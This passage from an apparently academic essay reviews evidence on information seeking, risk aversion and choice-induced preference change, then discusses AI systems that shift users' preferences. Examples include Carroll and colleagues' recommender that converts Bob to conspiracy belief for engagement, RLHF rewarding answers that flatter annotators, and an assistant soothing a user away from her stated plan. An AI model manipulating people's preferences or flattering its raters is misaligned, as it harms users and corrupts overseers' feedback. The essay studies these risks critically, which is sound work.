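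Monkeys behave similarly. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose whether to see a cue that revealed how much water was coming. The monkeys chose the cue, though it didn't change how much water they got. Dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists think signal reward prediction errors, responded more to the informative cues, and the size of the difference predicted how strongly an animal preferred them. Gershman notes that this doesn't establish that the neurons caused the preference.

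These experiments are good evidence that animals want some information for its own sake. But this only adds early information to the things they want, alongside food and water. Nothing in the results suggests that their desire for food came from a desire for information.

### Refusing free information

A drive to reduce uncertainty explains less well why some people would rather not know. Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited illness, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. A genetic test would remove this uncertainty, an information gain of 0.693 nats, and the result could help with decisions about children, work and savings. Yet Emily Oster and co-workers found in 2013 that people at risk tend to avoid the test and underestimate their risk. David Eil and Justin Rao found in 2011 that people avoided information about their own intelligence or attractiveness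 after a hint that it would be disappointing.

Expected information gain is never negative, so an agent that valued only the reduction of uncertainty might be indifferent to a free test but would never have a reason to refuse one. If someone does refuse, something else must outweigh the gain, most obviously the expectation of bad news. Caroline Charpentier and co-workers tested this in 2018 with lotteries whose results participants could see or ignore. Participants wanted to know more often when they expected to win than when they expected to lose.

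Gershman tries to explain why people both seek and avoid information with the model described earlier, in which an agent pursues positive reward prediction errors. Suppose a woman at risk of Huntington's values life without the disease at 10 and life with it at 2. Her true risk is 50%, so the average value of her future is 6. If she believes her risk is only 20%, her estimate is 8.4. A test would on average lower that estimate by 2.4, so she puts it off. If she believed her risk was 80%, her estimate would be 3.6, and she should want the test.

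The model explains the pigeons' choices only if they underestimate how much food is coming. Gershman suggests that a long wait between the light and the food makes the amount harder to judge, which pulls the estimate towards a low starting expectation. Pigeons choose the less rewarding option mainly when the wait is long, which supports this suggestion. But nobody measured the birds' expectations separately, so their pessimism is inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The prediction about people is easier to test, because researchers can ask them how likely they think bad news is before offering it.

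Whichever account is right, news is bad only for someone who already prefers one outcome to another. The woman dreads the test because she wants to be healthy. Information avoidance is therefore evidence against a pure drive to reduce uncertainty and for the view that the value of information depends on preferences that don't come from information.

### Caution from imprecise numbers

Many people turn down small bets that would make them money on average. Economists usually explain caution about money by saying that an extra euro matters less the more money someone has, but winning or losing €10 hardly changes anyone's wealth. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that the caution comes from how people represent numbers. When people judge the number of dots on a screen without counting, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the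 number of dots. There is evidence that people also have an approximate sense of the size of numbers written as digits, and that they rely on it for quick judgements.

Suppose Ana can take a sure amount C or a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. In the model, she works from a noisy impression of each amount, which scatters around the logarithm of the true amount with a standard deviation of ν. She also has a sense of what amounts people typically offer her, and σ is the spread of those amounts on the same logarithmic scale. Her best guess lies between her impression and the typical amount, and the weight on her impression is

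w = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

She gambles if p times her guess for X exceeds her guess for C. It follows that she accepts exactly half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/w)

With perfect perception, w is 1 and she is indifferent at fair odds. Any noise lowers w below 1, so she needs better than fair odds to take the gamble.

If σ is 0.4 and ν is 0.2, w is 0.8. Ana's guesses make large and small amounts seem closer together than they are, so a prize twice the size of the sure amount seems on average only about 1.74 times as large. Offered €10 for certain or a coin flip for €20, she takes the coin flip only about 27% of the time. The prize has to reach €23.78 before she takes the flip half the time. With half the noise in her impressions, €20.89 would be enough. The noise makes her choices both variable and cautious, even though her only aim is to end up with as much money as possible. An observer using an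 ordinary softmax model would attribute the variation to noise but the caution to her preferences.

Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of winning a larger one. They used awkward figures to discourage exact arithmetic and repeated each choice in a random order. Their model implies that choices depend only on the ratio of the two amounts, which held well except at the largest sure amount. When they fitted each student separately, the data favoured their model over the best standard alternative in the main analysis by a factor of more than 10²⁶. The standard alternatives attributed risk aversion to the student's utility function and added noise afterwards.

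Other findings support the same view. People whose choices are more random also tend to be more cautious, and Gerhardt and co-workers found that giving people something else to remember made them more cautious. We wouldn't expect either result if caution were simply a lasting taste. The model doesn't explain everything, though. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more risk-averse when real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars, and Khaw and colleagues accept that the declining value of extra money may matter at that scale.

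This is strong evidence that uncertainty influences choice, but it is no evidence that preferences originate in uncertainty, because the model assumes a desire for money.

### Gambles with the risk removed

The most disputed experiment on this question concerns a broader pattern in how people value gambles. People typically pay more than the average payoff for a small chance of a gain, and less than the average payoff for a large chance. Similarly, they pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a loss, and less than the average loss to avoid a large chance. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, confirmed this fourfold pattern and found that the size of the stakes also affects it. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, the pattern arises because people give probabilities distorted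 weights. The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns appear even without risk. Participants saw, for example, a set of 100 boxes, of which 90 contained $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay its contents. In the "mirror" version, it would open every box and pay the average, which is $22.50 for certain. Participants valued each set by choosing between it and a series of increasing sure amounts. Because the mirror version involves no risk, risk preferences can't justify valuing this one at anything but $22.50.

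In the main group of 184 people, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in one version also tended to show them more strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what economists call risk preference consists of mistakes people make because the options are hard to value. The match was weaker among students who stood to earn five times as much, with the fourfold pattern 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries and loss aversion 54% as strong.

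The critics replied that many participants hadn't understood the task. In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) report that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Most of the remaining quarter valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid out, and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

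Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose four people in five value every mirror correctly, and the fifth clicks at random between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50. The mean value for 10 full boxes will be $4.50 instead of $2.50, and the mean for 90 full boxes will be $20.50 instead of $22.50. The group appears to overvalue the small share and undervalue the large one. Someone who clicks at random in mirrors will probably do so in lotteries too, so carelessness would also produce a correlation between mirror and lottery valuations.

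Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the critics' result depends on using medians. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean value assigned to mirrors differed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, with p below 0.001 in every task. About three quarters of all departures from the correct value were in that direction. Oprea also argued that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules and did so. Only 12% of all errors both occurred on the last question and looked like confusion between mirrors and lotteries.

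The point about means settles little, because in the example with one careless person in five, the mean moves and the median doesn't, which is the pattern the two sides disagree about. The direction of the departures doesn't settle the disagreement either, since random clicks between $0 and $25 land above $2.50 about 90% of the time and above $6.25 about 75% of the time. The evidence that people learned from the questions is a better answer to the claim that they mistook mirrors for lotteries, but it doesn't rule out carelessness.

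Asking people to choose between a set of boxes and one sure amount is a better test, because random answers then pull the results towards an even split. Early results from this method conflicted. Ferdinand Vieider found almost the same choices in mirrors as in lotteries, while George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) later reported several such experiments with more than 4,000 people. In one, 1,200 people saw options presented much as in Oprea's study. The sure amount was better in half of the tasks and worse in the rest, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would choose it 50% of the time.

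| Participants, in their first block of tasks | Chose the sure amount over a lottery | Chose the sure amount over a riskless version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 78% | 60% |
| With a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% |
| At least one comprehension error | 75% | 58% |
| No comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

People who understood the task were as cautious as anyone about real lotteries and showed no bias in the riskless versions. This also counts against Oprea's suggestion that comprehension errors mainly reveal people who make little effort everywhere, because those people should then have shown the pattern more strongly in lotteries too. In another experiment, participants described each option before choosing. When they described a riskless option as risky, they picked the sure amount 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they didn't.

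Bernheim and colleagues studied caution about small bets and one other pattern, but not the full fourfold pattern or loss aversion. For caution, their results are much stronger evidence than the original match between mirrors and lotteries, but they don't show that the caution is a true preference. In one experiment, 82% of participants reported doing calculations in the riskless tasks, but only 48% did for the lotteries. People may work out the riskless options exactly and judge lotteries by feel. If so, the imprecision that Khaw and colleagues describe could still explain their caution about lotteries.

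Even if Oprea were entirely right, participants would be making mistakes in pursuit of money they already wanted, so the experiment can't show that uncertainty gave them their goals. A value learner could still use the results to decide whether to copy people's apparent attitudes to risk or correct them.

### Does choosing change what people like?

The case that preferences originate in uncertainty would be stronger if people had no definite values before making a choice but had them afterward. The oldest evidence comes from Jack Brehm, who in 1956 asked women to rate household appliances such as toasters. Each woman chose one of two appliances to take home and then rated them all again. On average, the chosen appliance's rating rose and the rejected one's fell, widening the gap between them. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having given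 up something good and so come to think less of it.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the ratings would spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana's true values for two mugs are 6 and 4, but in the first rating she happens to give both a 5. The experimenter offers her the pair because the ratings are equal, and she picks the mug she prefers three times in four. Her second ratings will average 6 and 4, so on average the chosen mug ends up 2 points ahead when she picks the better one and 2 points behind when she doesn't. The average spread is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2, or 1, although her values never changed. The proof assumes little more than that ratings are noisy and that choices follow preferences better than chance.

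Chen and Risen also asked people to rate everything twice before choosing. The ratings still spread apart in favour of the items people went on to choose, and a choice can't have caused a change that came before it. Later researchers use this order as a control. If the usual order gives Ana a spread of 1.4 and the control gives 1, choosing accounts for only 0.4. Much of the older evidence therefore can't show that choosing changes preferences, but in 2021 Maya Enisman and co-workers combined 43 studies that avoided the problem and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

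People can sometimes form a preference without thinking about the options. In a 2010 study, Tali Sharot and co-workers told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed by too fast to read, but the screen showed only nonsense. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer had made the choice. The belief "I chose this" seems to have created a small preference, much as people in choice blindness experiments sometimes come to favour an option they only think they picked. Uncertainty allowed the change, since nobody could have had a reason for the choice, but the belief about having chosen determined which destination's rating rose.

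### Thinking until the values separate

According to Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), later research shows that choices change preferences mostly when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Douglas Lee and Jean Daunizeau proposed in 2020 that this happens because, when two options seem equally good, people think harder about them, notice things they had overlooked and revise how much they value each one until they feel confident enough to choose. If so, much of the change comes before the choice and helps to produce it.

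In one experiment, people rated foods and said how certain they were of each rating. They then chose between foods they had rated about equally, reported their confidence in each choice, and rated the foods again. The ratings of the chosen and rejected foods moved further apart when people had been less certain of their first ratings, and also when they were more confident in their choice.

We would expect this if thinking supplies evidence about value. Suppose Ana's first estimate for a food has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a minute's thought gives her a new impression with the same standard deviation. If she weights the two by their precision, her estimate will typically move by about 1.4 points. If her first estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the same minute of thought will typically move it by 0.12 points.

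Two things weaken the result. Ratings that people are unsure of are probably also noisier, so by Chen and Risen's argument, some of the extra spread would appear even if people didn't revise their values. Reported certainty also may not measure how sure people are of their preferences. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they weren't fully confident in a choice between lotteries, the most important reason in half of the cases was that the option they chose was risky, which is uncertainty about the outcome rather than about what they wanted. This is less of a problem with foods, but people may still be unsure how a particular apple will taste.

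The calculation also assumes that Ana's new impression is evidence about a value that already exists, as in Plott's hypothesis that people discover what they want. If she is instead constructing the value from such impressions, her ratings would still spread and her certainty would still rise.

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) looked for changes in value over a series of choices between snacks. The algorithm started with the value people had stated for each snack. After every choice, it raised the value of the chosen snack a little and lowered the value of the rejected one. The revised values predicted people's choices, and how long they took, better than the stated values did. They also better explained activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that tracks how much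 people value things.

Part of the improvement could come from correcting poor ratings. If Ana said she would pay €1 for crisps but has always valued them at €2, the algorithm will correct the error from her choices. But such an error stays the same throughout the session, so it can't explain why Zylberberg and colleagues found that choices close together in time depend on one another. They explain this with a model in which people draw samples of evidence about each snack until the evidence favours one strongly enough. What comes to mind in one choice tends to come to mind again soon afterwards. If Ana has just been thinking about salt, she will be more likely to choose crisps for a while.

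In this model, some of what looks like noise around a fixed value is change in the value itself. An observer who fits one number to the session gets an average, which may be good enough for stocking a vending machine but will mispredict the next choice. The experiment supports the view that people construct values while they deliberate, and uncertainty contributes by keeping them thinking. But how a sample counts depends on tastes the person already has. Remembering how salty the crisps are counts in their favour only if Ana likes salt, and becoming more certain about the salt won't make her like it.

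## AI systems that change the preferences they learn

In the snack experiments, what people valued shifted with what had just come to mind. An app that decides what people see next can cause such shifts too. Suppose Ana goes to café A on three mornings out of four and café B on the rest. An app starts recommending B, and a month later she splits her visits evenly. A learner that assumes fixed preferences and the softmax rule will revise its estimate of the difference in value between the cafés from 1.10 to 0, as if the earlier estimate had been wrong. It cannot represent the possibility that the recommendations may have created the new taste. If engineers train the app to maximize accepted recommendations, it scores better whenever Ana comes to like things that are easy to supply.

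### A reward function that can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this situation with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Besides the state of the world, s, each step has a parameter θ, which determines the person's current reward function, R_θ. An action a leads to new values of both, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

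so it can change what the person wants as well as what the person gets. The model also lets any version of the person evaluate any event. Ana can say today how much she would dislike being talked into something, even if she would be delighted with it afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state. It covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current reward learning methods do not separate them. A change in θ is therefore not always a change in preference.

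In their leading example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob or do nothing. The content turns him into a believer, but only for as long as the system keeps showing it. As he is now, Bob gives a day without the content a score of 10 and a day with it −100. As a believer, he would give a day without it −100 and a day with it 100. The table gives totals over three days, starting with Bob as he is now.

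| Whose scores count | Do nothing | Show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now, for all three days | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer, for all three days | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each day, for that day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end, for all three days | 30 | 300 |

The third row uses the natural way to score a recommender system, since engineers usually count clicks as they happen. Over two days, converting Bob earns a reward of 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three days or more, converting him earns more, so the system converts him even if no one has instructed it to manipulate anyone.

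Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward per step is higher afterward than any it could achieve without the change.

The sum in the third row assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, which is also a problem for Pettigrew's weighted average of selves. If Bob the believer got only 5 a day from the content, the system would never convert him. Each self would also have a reason to exaggerate. The current Bob could protect himself by scoring the content at −10,000, and the believer could respond by scoring it at 10,000.

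### Eight ways to choose an evaluator

A designer has to decide which of a person's reward functions should score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Can lock people in, or push them into a life they come to hate |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, for that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
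| Constrained real-time reward | The same, but the system must leave the course of θ as it would have been | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current person, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Allows any change that people end up approving |
| Natural shifts reward | The people they would have become without the system | Can't help them do better than that, and can still harm them |
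| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become; none may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Existing methods resemble several of these, though the match depends on simplifying assumptions. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to optimising the final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters annotators or hides its faults can then score well by changing how they judge it. Training a reward model first and then optimising a system against it for a long time is closer to optimising the initial reward.

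The initial reward would protect Bob as he is now. But if he were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and if he recovered by chance, it would convert him again. Learning his preferences again every month might not help, because a believer would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he gets a reward of −10 per step by the standards of the poet he has become. The natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

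Shortening the planning horizon would protect Bob, since converting him is worthwhile only over three days or more, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. Clickbait brings an immediate reward, and the loss comes later, when readers stop trusting the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead will therefore always choose clickbait, and planning further ahead can prevent this. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

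In a cooking game, both the initial reward and the real-time reward give a robot bad incentives. The robot and a person make soup, and each soup needs three onions. At first the person enjoys only delivering finished soups, but doing a task makes them like it more, and each onion they carry moves their taste halfway towards enjoying only carrying onions. The real-time reward gives the robot a reason to block the plates until the person gives in and carries onions, because someone who likes carrying onions enjoys three steps per soup instead of one. The initial reward gives the robot a reason to keep the person away from onions altogether, even when carrying one would help the team, because a person who came to like carrying onions would deliver fewer soups.

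ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal and the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that no other improves on for every version. This rules out converting Bob, but it also gives a veto to versions of him that may never exist. Suppose the system could show Bob a weather forecast that he would like, but that Bob the believer would object to because he thinks forecasters are part of the plot. ParetoUD forbids the forecast as long as the system could turn Bob into a believer.

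### The same numbers, the opposite judgement

Carroll and colleagues have a good argument that no ninth notion of this kind would avoid all these problems. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exercise has given her energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

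Diana's numbers are identical to Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must either nudge Diana and convert Bob or leave both alone. Many people would want to nudge Diana and protect Bob because of facts the model leaves out, such as whether Diana hired the trainer or whether the content Bob sees is false. A modeller could add such facts, but would first have to know that they matter.

Describing the changing preferences with one fixed function, as one can for Gershman's two-level agents, does not help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has settled how to score whole histories, an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward can represent the problem exactly. But the fixed function contains the designer's decision about which version of Bob to listen to. A designer who writes the function without noticing that decision will probably have chosen the real-time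 reward.

### Simulations and field experiments

Simulations suggest that ordinary training could find such strategies. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained recommender systems on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. Systems that planned ahead for engagement had an incentive to shift users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Penalising systems for moving users' tastes off the course they would otherwise have taken reduced this manipulation while still keeping users engaged. Because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed, the experiment is evidence of how an optimiser treats people whose tastes can be shifted, but it doesn't measure how easily real people's tastes shift.

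Field experiments study people on real platforms, but most measure something other than preference. In one cited by Kanwal and Tran, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, by about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. The effect is real but tiny, and it concerns the emotion people expressed that week, which may reflect the mood of the conversation more than what anyone wanted.

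Another experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite comes closer. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and co-workers paid some of about 1,700 Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks. Compared with the rest, these users followed the news less, and their political views were about 0.16 standard deviations less polarised. Their reported well-being was about 0.09 standard deviations higher. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less. They also asked for less money to stay away again, which is harder to explain as a change in behaviour alone. But they may have discovered that they could do without Facebook, rather than come to want different things. The experiment also removed the whole platform, so it can't isolate the effect of the system that ranks posts.

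An experiment around the 2020 election did isolate the effect of ranking. Andrew Guess and co-workers studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarisation, knowledge or other main attitudes. But three months may be too short to undo any effects of years of ranked feeds, and political attitudes are probably among the harder ones to change.

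The best-known evidence that chatbots can change people lastingly concerns beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and co-workers had about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. After three rounds, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The experiment was the reverse of Bob's story, but it makes the story more plausible, since a short conversation can evidently have a lasting effect. However, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, and they didn't test whether a chatbot trained only to please people would learn to persuade by itself.

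Kanwal and Tran also report that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and that generative AI improves individuals' creative work while making the results less diverse. Both effects could occur without anyone's preferences changing. For example, if Ana loves jazz and Ben loves folk, but their apps offer only pop, both will play pop and may return to their own music once they can find it.

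To tell whether a system changed people's preferences or only the options they were shown, researchers would have to offer exposed and unexposed people the same choice, away from the platform and some time after the exposure ended. They would also have to check what people believe about the options. Of the experiments discussed here, the one in which Allcott's team asked about a payment comes closest to this test. Together, the experiments make lasting influence credible, but inferring that a system changed what people want because it changed what they did still relies mostly on theory.

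### The case for holding the target still

One defence of treating preferences as fixed doesn't depend on psychology. A designer can accept that Bob's preferences change and still freeze a record of them, so that the system gains nothing by changing him. Judged by Bob's current preferences, converting him lowers the score by 330 points over three days. A system that keeps updating its target to match Bob's preferences can improve its score by changing what he wants. Treating preferences as derived makes this danger worse if it leads engineers to build systems that model which influences produce them.

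Carroll and colleagues accept that the frozen record removes the direct incentive to tamper with it. They object that influence can still occur as a side effect, as it does when Derek becomes a poet, and that people sometimes ought to change. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a patient, Charlie, who at that point endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, though Charlie might later have come to question them.

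These objections are serious for a therapist or a lifelong assistant, but much less so for a service that runs for an afternoon. The defence is also stronger if the record only limits what the system may do, since Derek's early ambition would then not oblige anyone to make him a poet. But limits can also trap people in their earlier preferences. Charlie's might rule out a treatment he would later be grateful for. And if a recommender has already been shaping someone's preferences for years when the record is made, freezing the record preserves those changes.

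### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems stop using a person's preferences as their target. They think fitted rewards suit only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. For other tasks, an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. For a general assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant.

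This adds what was missing from the numbers for Bob and Diana. A personal trainer may nag a tired client who signed up for it, but a news service should not try to turn its readers into believers. Norms can also govern how people are influenced without settling what they should come to want. A rule against deceiving readers applies even if deception would make them happier, and nobody has to decide what Bob ought to want before applying it.

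Someone must still decide which changes are good, but that decision moves from the person who writes the reward function to the people who negotiate the role. This is an improvement if the negotiation is fair and open. It is harder to see how it works for roles without a settled tradition. People have argued for centuries about what a doctor may do to change a patient's mind, but only briefly about what an AI companion may do. The negotiators also have their own preferences, and if they have spent years with the systems they are judging, those systems may have shaped some of them.

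### Rules for how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran's "constructive alignment" makes preference change itself the thing to manage. Their model tracks the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs separately, as well as the system's actions and the design of the interface. The system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole history, subject to five constraints:

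- Coherence: the system shouldn't set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values too much against one another.
- Endorsement: the person, looking back at the end, shouldn't regret too much of what happened.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
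- Empowerment: when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping the person's options open.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case that tests these criteria well. A woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries leads to more satisfaction than holding her to her plan, so it soothes them. She ends up eating badly, at peace with herself and pleased with the assistant. Coherence favours this outcome, because her wants no longer conflict with her goals. Endorsement allows it, because by the time she looks back, the assistant has already changed her preferences. Epistemic integrity forbids it if the assistant soothed her with false claims about her health, but not if it merely changed the subject whenever she worried. The case against the outcome therefore rests mostly on bounded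 influence.

Bounded influence depends on a baseline and a budget. Suppose a tutor gives Ana a small, lasting taste for poetry, worth 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kanwal and Tran add up the gap from the baseline at every step. With daily steps and a budget of 1, the total reaches the budget in 20 days, even though Ana's taste doesn't change after the first day. A designer can avoid this by raising the budget or by taking a human tutor as the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran allow. But either choice requires a judgement about how much influence is too much. They acknowledge that the constraints are normative choices and not the only reasonable ones, and that a baseline of no intervention fails people whose preferences are already on a harmful course, such as addicts.

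Kanwal and Tran's scheme also keeps something fixed, namely the person's "true experienced well-being", which the system estimates and which includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. The constraints don't determine how to weigh a contented addict's satisfaction against the objective part, which is the old question about adaptive preferences. Their more practical suggestion is to scale requirements with influence, so that a system that barely affects people can use a simple model of preference, while one that is persistent and personal needs stronger guarantees.

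### Richer descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025) proposes replacing bare preferences with "thick" descriptions that include norms, roles and obligations. It also extends alignment beyond single systems to the organisations and institutions around them, and would require each level to be able to justify itself to the others. A system using such a description might record that Bob watches conspiracy content because he cares about not being fooled. It could then serve that concern by offering him better evidence, a response it could not infer from a count of his clicks.

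Richer descriptions do have an advantage, because people can inspect and dispute a stated reason in a way they can't dispute a score of 1.10. They make it easier to see what has changed, but they don't show whether the change was good. Bob the believer could describe his values just as richly, including duties to warn his neighbours and a role in a community of people who he thinks know the truth. For the system to prefer his earlier values, someone has to supply a standard for choosing between the two sets. Kanwal and Tran object instead that the proposal describes what coherence between the levels would look like but offers no mechanism for training a system to produce it.

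### Taking people's word for it

Developers have had to adopt a workable approach in the meantime. In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to understand human intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions, but it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. This claim about evidence doesn't require the values behind an instruction to be fixed, or even to exist, before someone writes the instruction.

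Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to changing preferences. According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email and help them think it over, but it must not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz reads this as a duty to warn people and then let them do what they want.

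The rule avoids one of the traps in Bob's case, because a system that follows today's instruction gains nothing by changing tomorrow's unless its training also rewards it for later approval. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new text also tells models not to say what they think people want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document. A model's incentives come from training, so a written rule against flattery does little if users' ratings still reward flattery.

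Instructions can also conflict over time. The woman who asked her assistant to refuse fast food later ordered a burger, and both instructions were clear. The assistant can remind her of the first and ask whether she has changed her mind. If she says yes, it still has to decide whether to follow her new instruction or the earlier one, which she gave in anticipation of this moment. It also has to decide whether its own behavior in the months between influenced her answer.

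## Values learned by people and by language models

Whether the assistant changed what the woman values, or only what she ordered, depends on how experience turns into values. Alignment researchers have proposed several accounts that all give learning a large role, but disagree about how much the genes supply and whether people can be wrong about their own values. Language models provide a second set of cases, because researchers can give a model thousands of choices and check whether training has left it with anything like a stable ranking.

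### Many motives from one history of reward

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, which holds that human values consist of "shards." *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a shard as an influence on decisions, formed by past reward and activated by particular situations.

Suppose Ana tells a joke and her friend smiles, which triggers reward in Ana's brain. Her brain then assigns credit by strengthening the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to see the friend and remembering the joke. Those thoughts come to mind more easily in similar situations. After many such episodes, she has a friendship shard, and a message from the friend is enough to start her planning a visit. She forms other shards in the same way, through experiences with good coffee, praise and quiet afternoons.

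Reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, which need not include a wish for reward. Turner has stressed this point, which helps explain why most people don't want heroin. Ana may know that the drug would give her more reward than any café. But she has never taken it, so her brain has never strengthened the thoughts that lead to taking it, and her friendship shard gives her a reason to avoid it.

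The theory also implies that no simple ranking of cafés will fit Ana's choices in every situation. She goes to A for the quiet when she is alone, but suggests B when a friend is in town. Dietrich and List would say that different properties are salient in the two situations, and shard theory adds an account of how each property got its weight. According to LessWrong's *shard theory*, shards in a large network may be sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating with one another. This might explain akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Ana throws away her biscuits after lunch because she knows she will want to eat them later in front of the television.

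Nobody has yet specified what a shard is in the brain. Critics have asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Until someone answers these questions, a defender of shard theory can explain any choice by saying that a suitable shard was active.

### How much of the teaching is innate

Steven Byrnes, whose picture of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, gives innate circuits a larger role. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and starts with almost no knowledge of the world, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose design the genes largely determine. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* likens the steering subsystem to a teacher inside the brain. It sends signals that control what the learning subsystem learns from, and when. These signals resemble the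 reward functions used in AI training, but they are far more varied and differ between species.

In Byrnes's account, when Ana thinks of visiting a friend, learned circuits predict how her steering subsystem will respond, and the thought gets a positive or negative valence. She tends to keep and act on thoughts with positive valence and to drop the rest. The innate settings can also change without learning. For example, sex drive rises at puberty because the body matures.

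The two theories have much in common. One of shard theory's authors knew of no neuroscience on which they disagreed with Byrnes, and Byrnes more or less accepts that genes can specify only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. They still disagree about how elaborate those rewards are. If a small child does what adults tell her, shard theory suggests that she learned to because obeying brought food and comfort. Byrnes would expect innate social drives to play a larger part.

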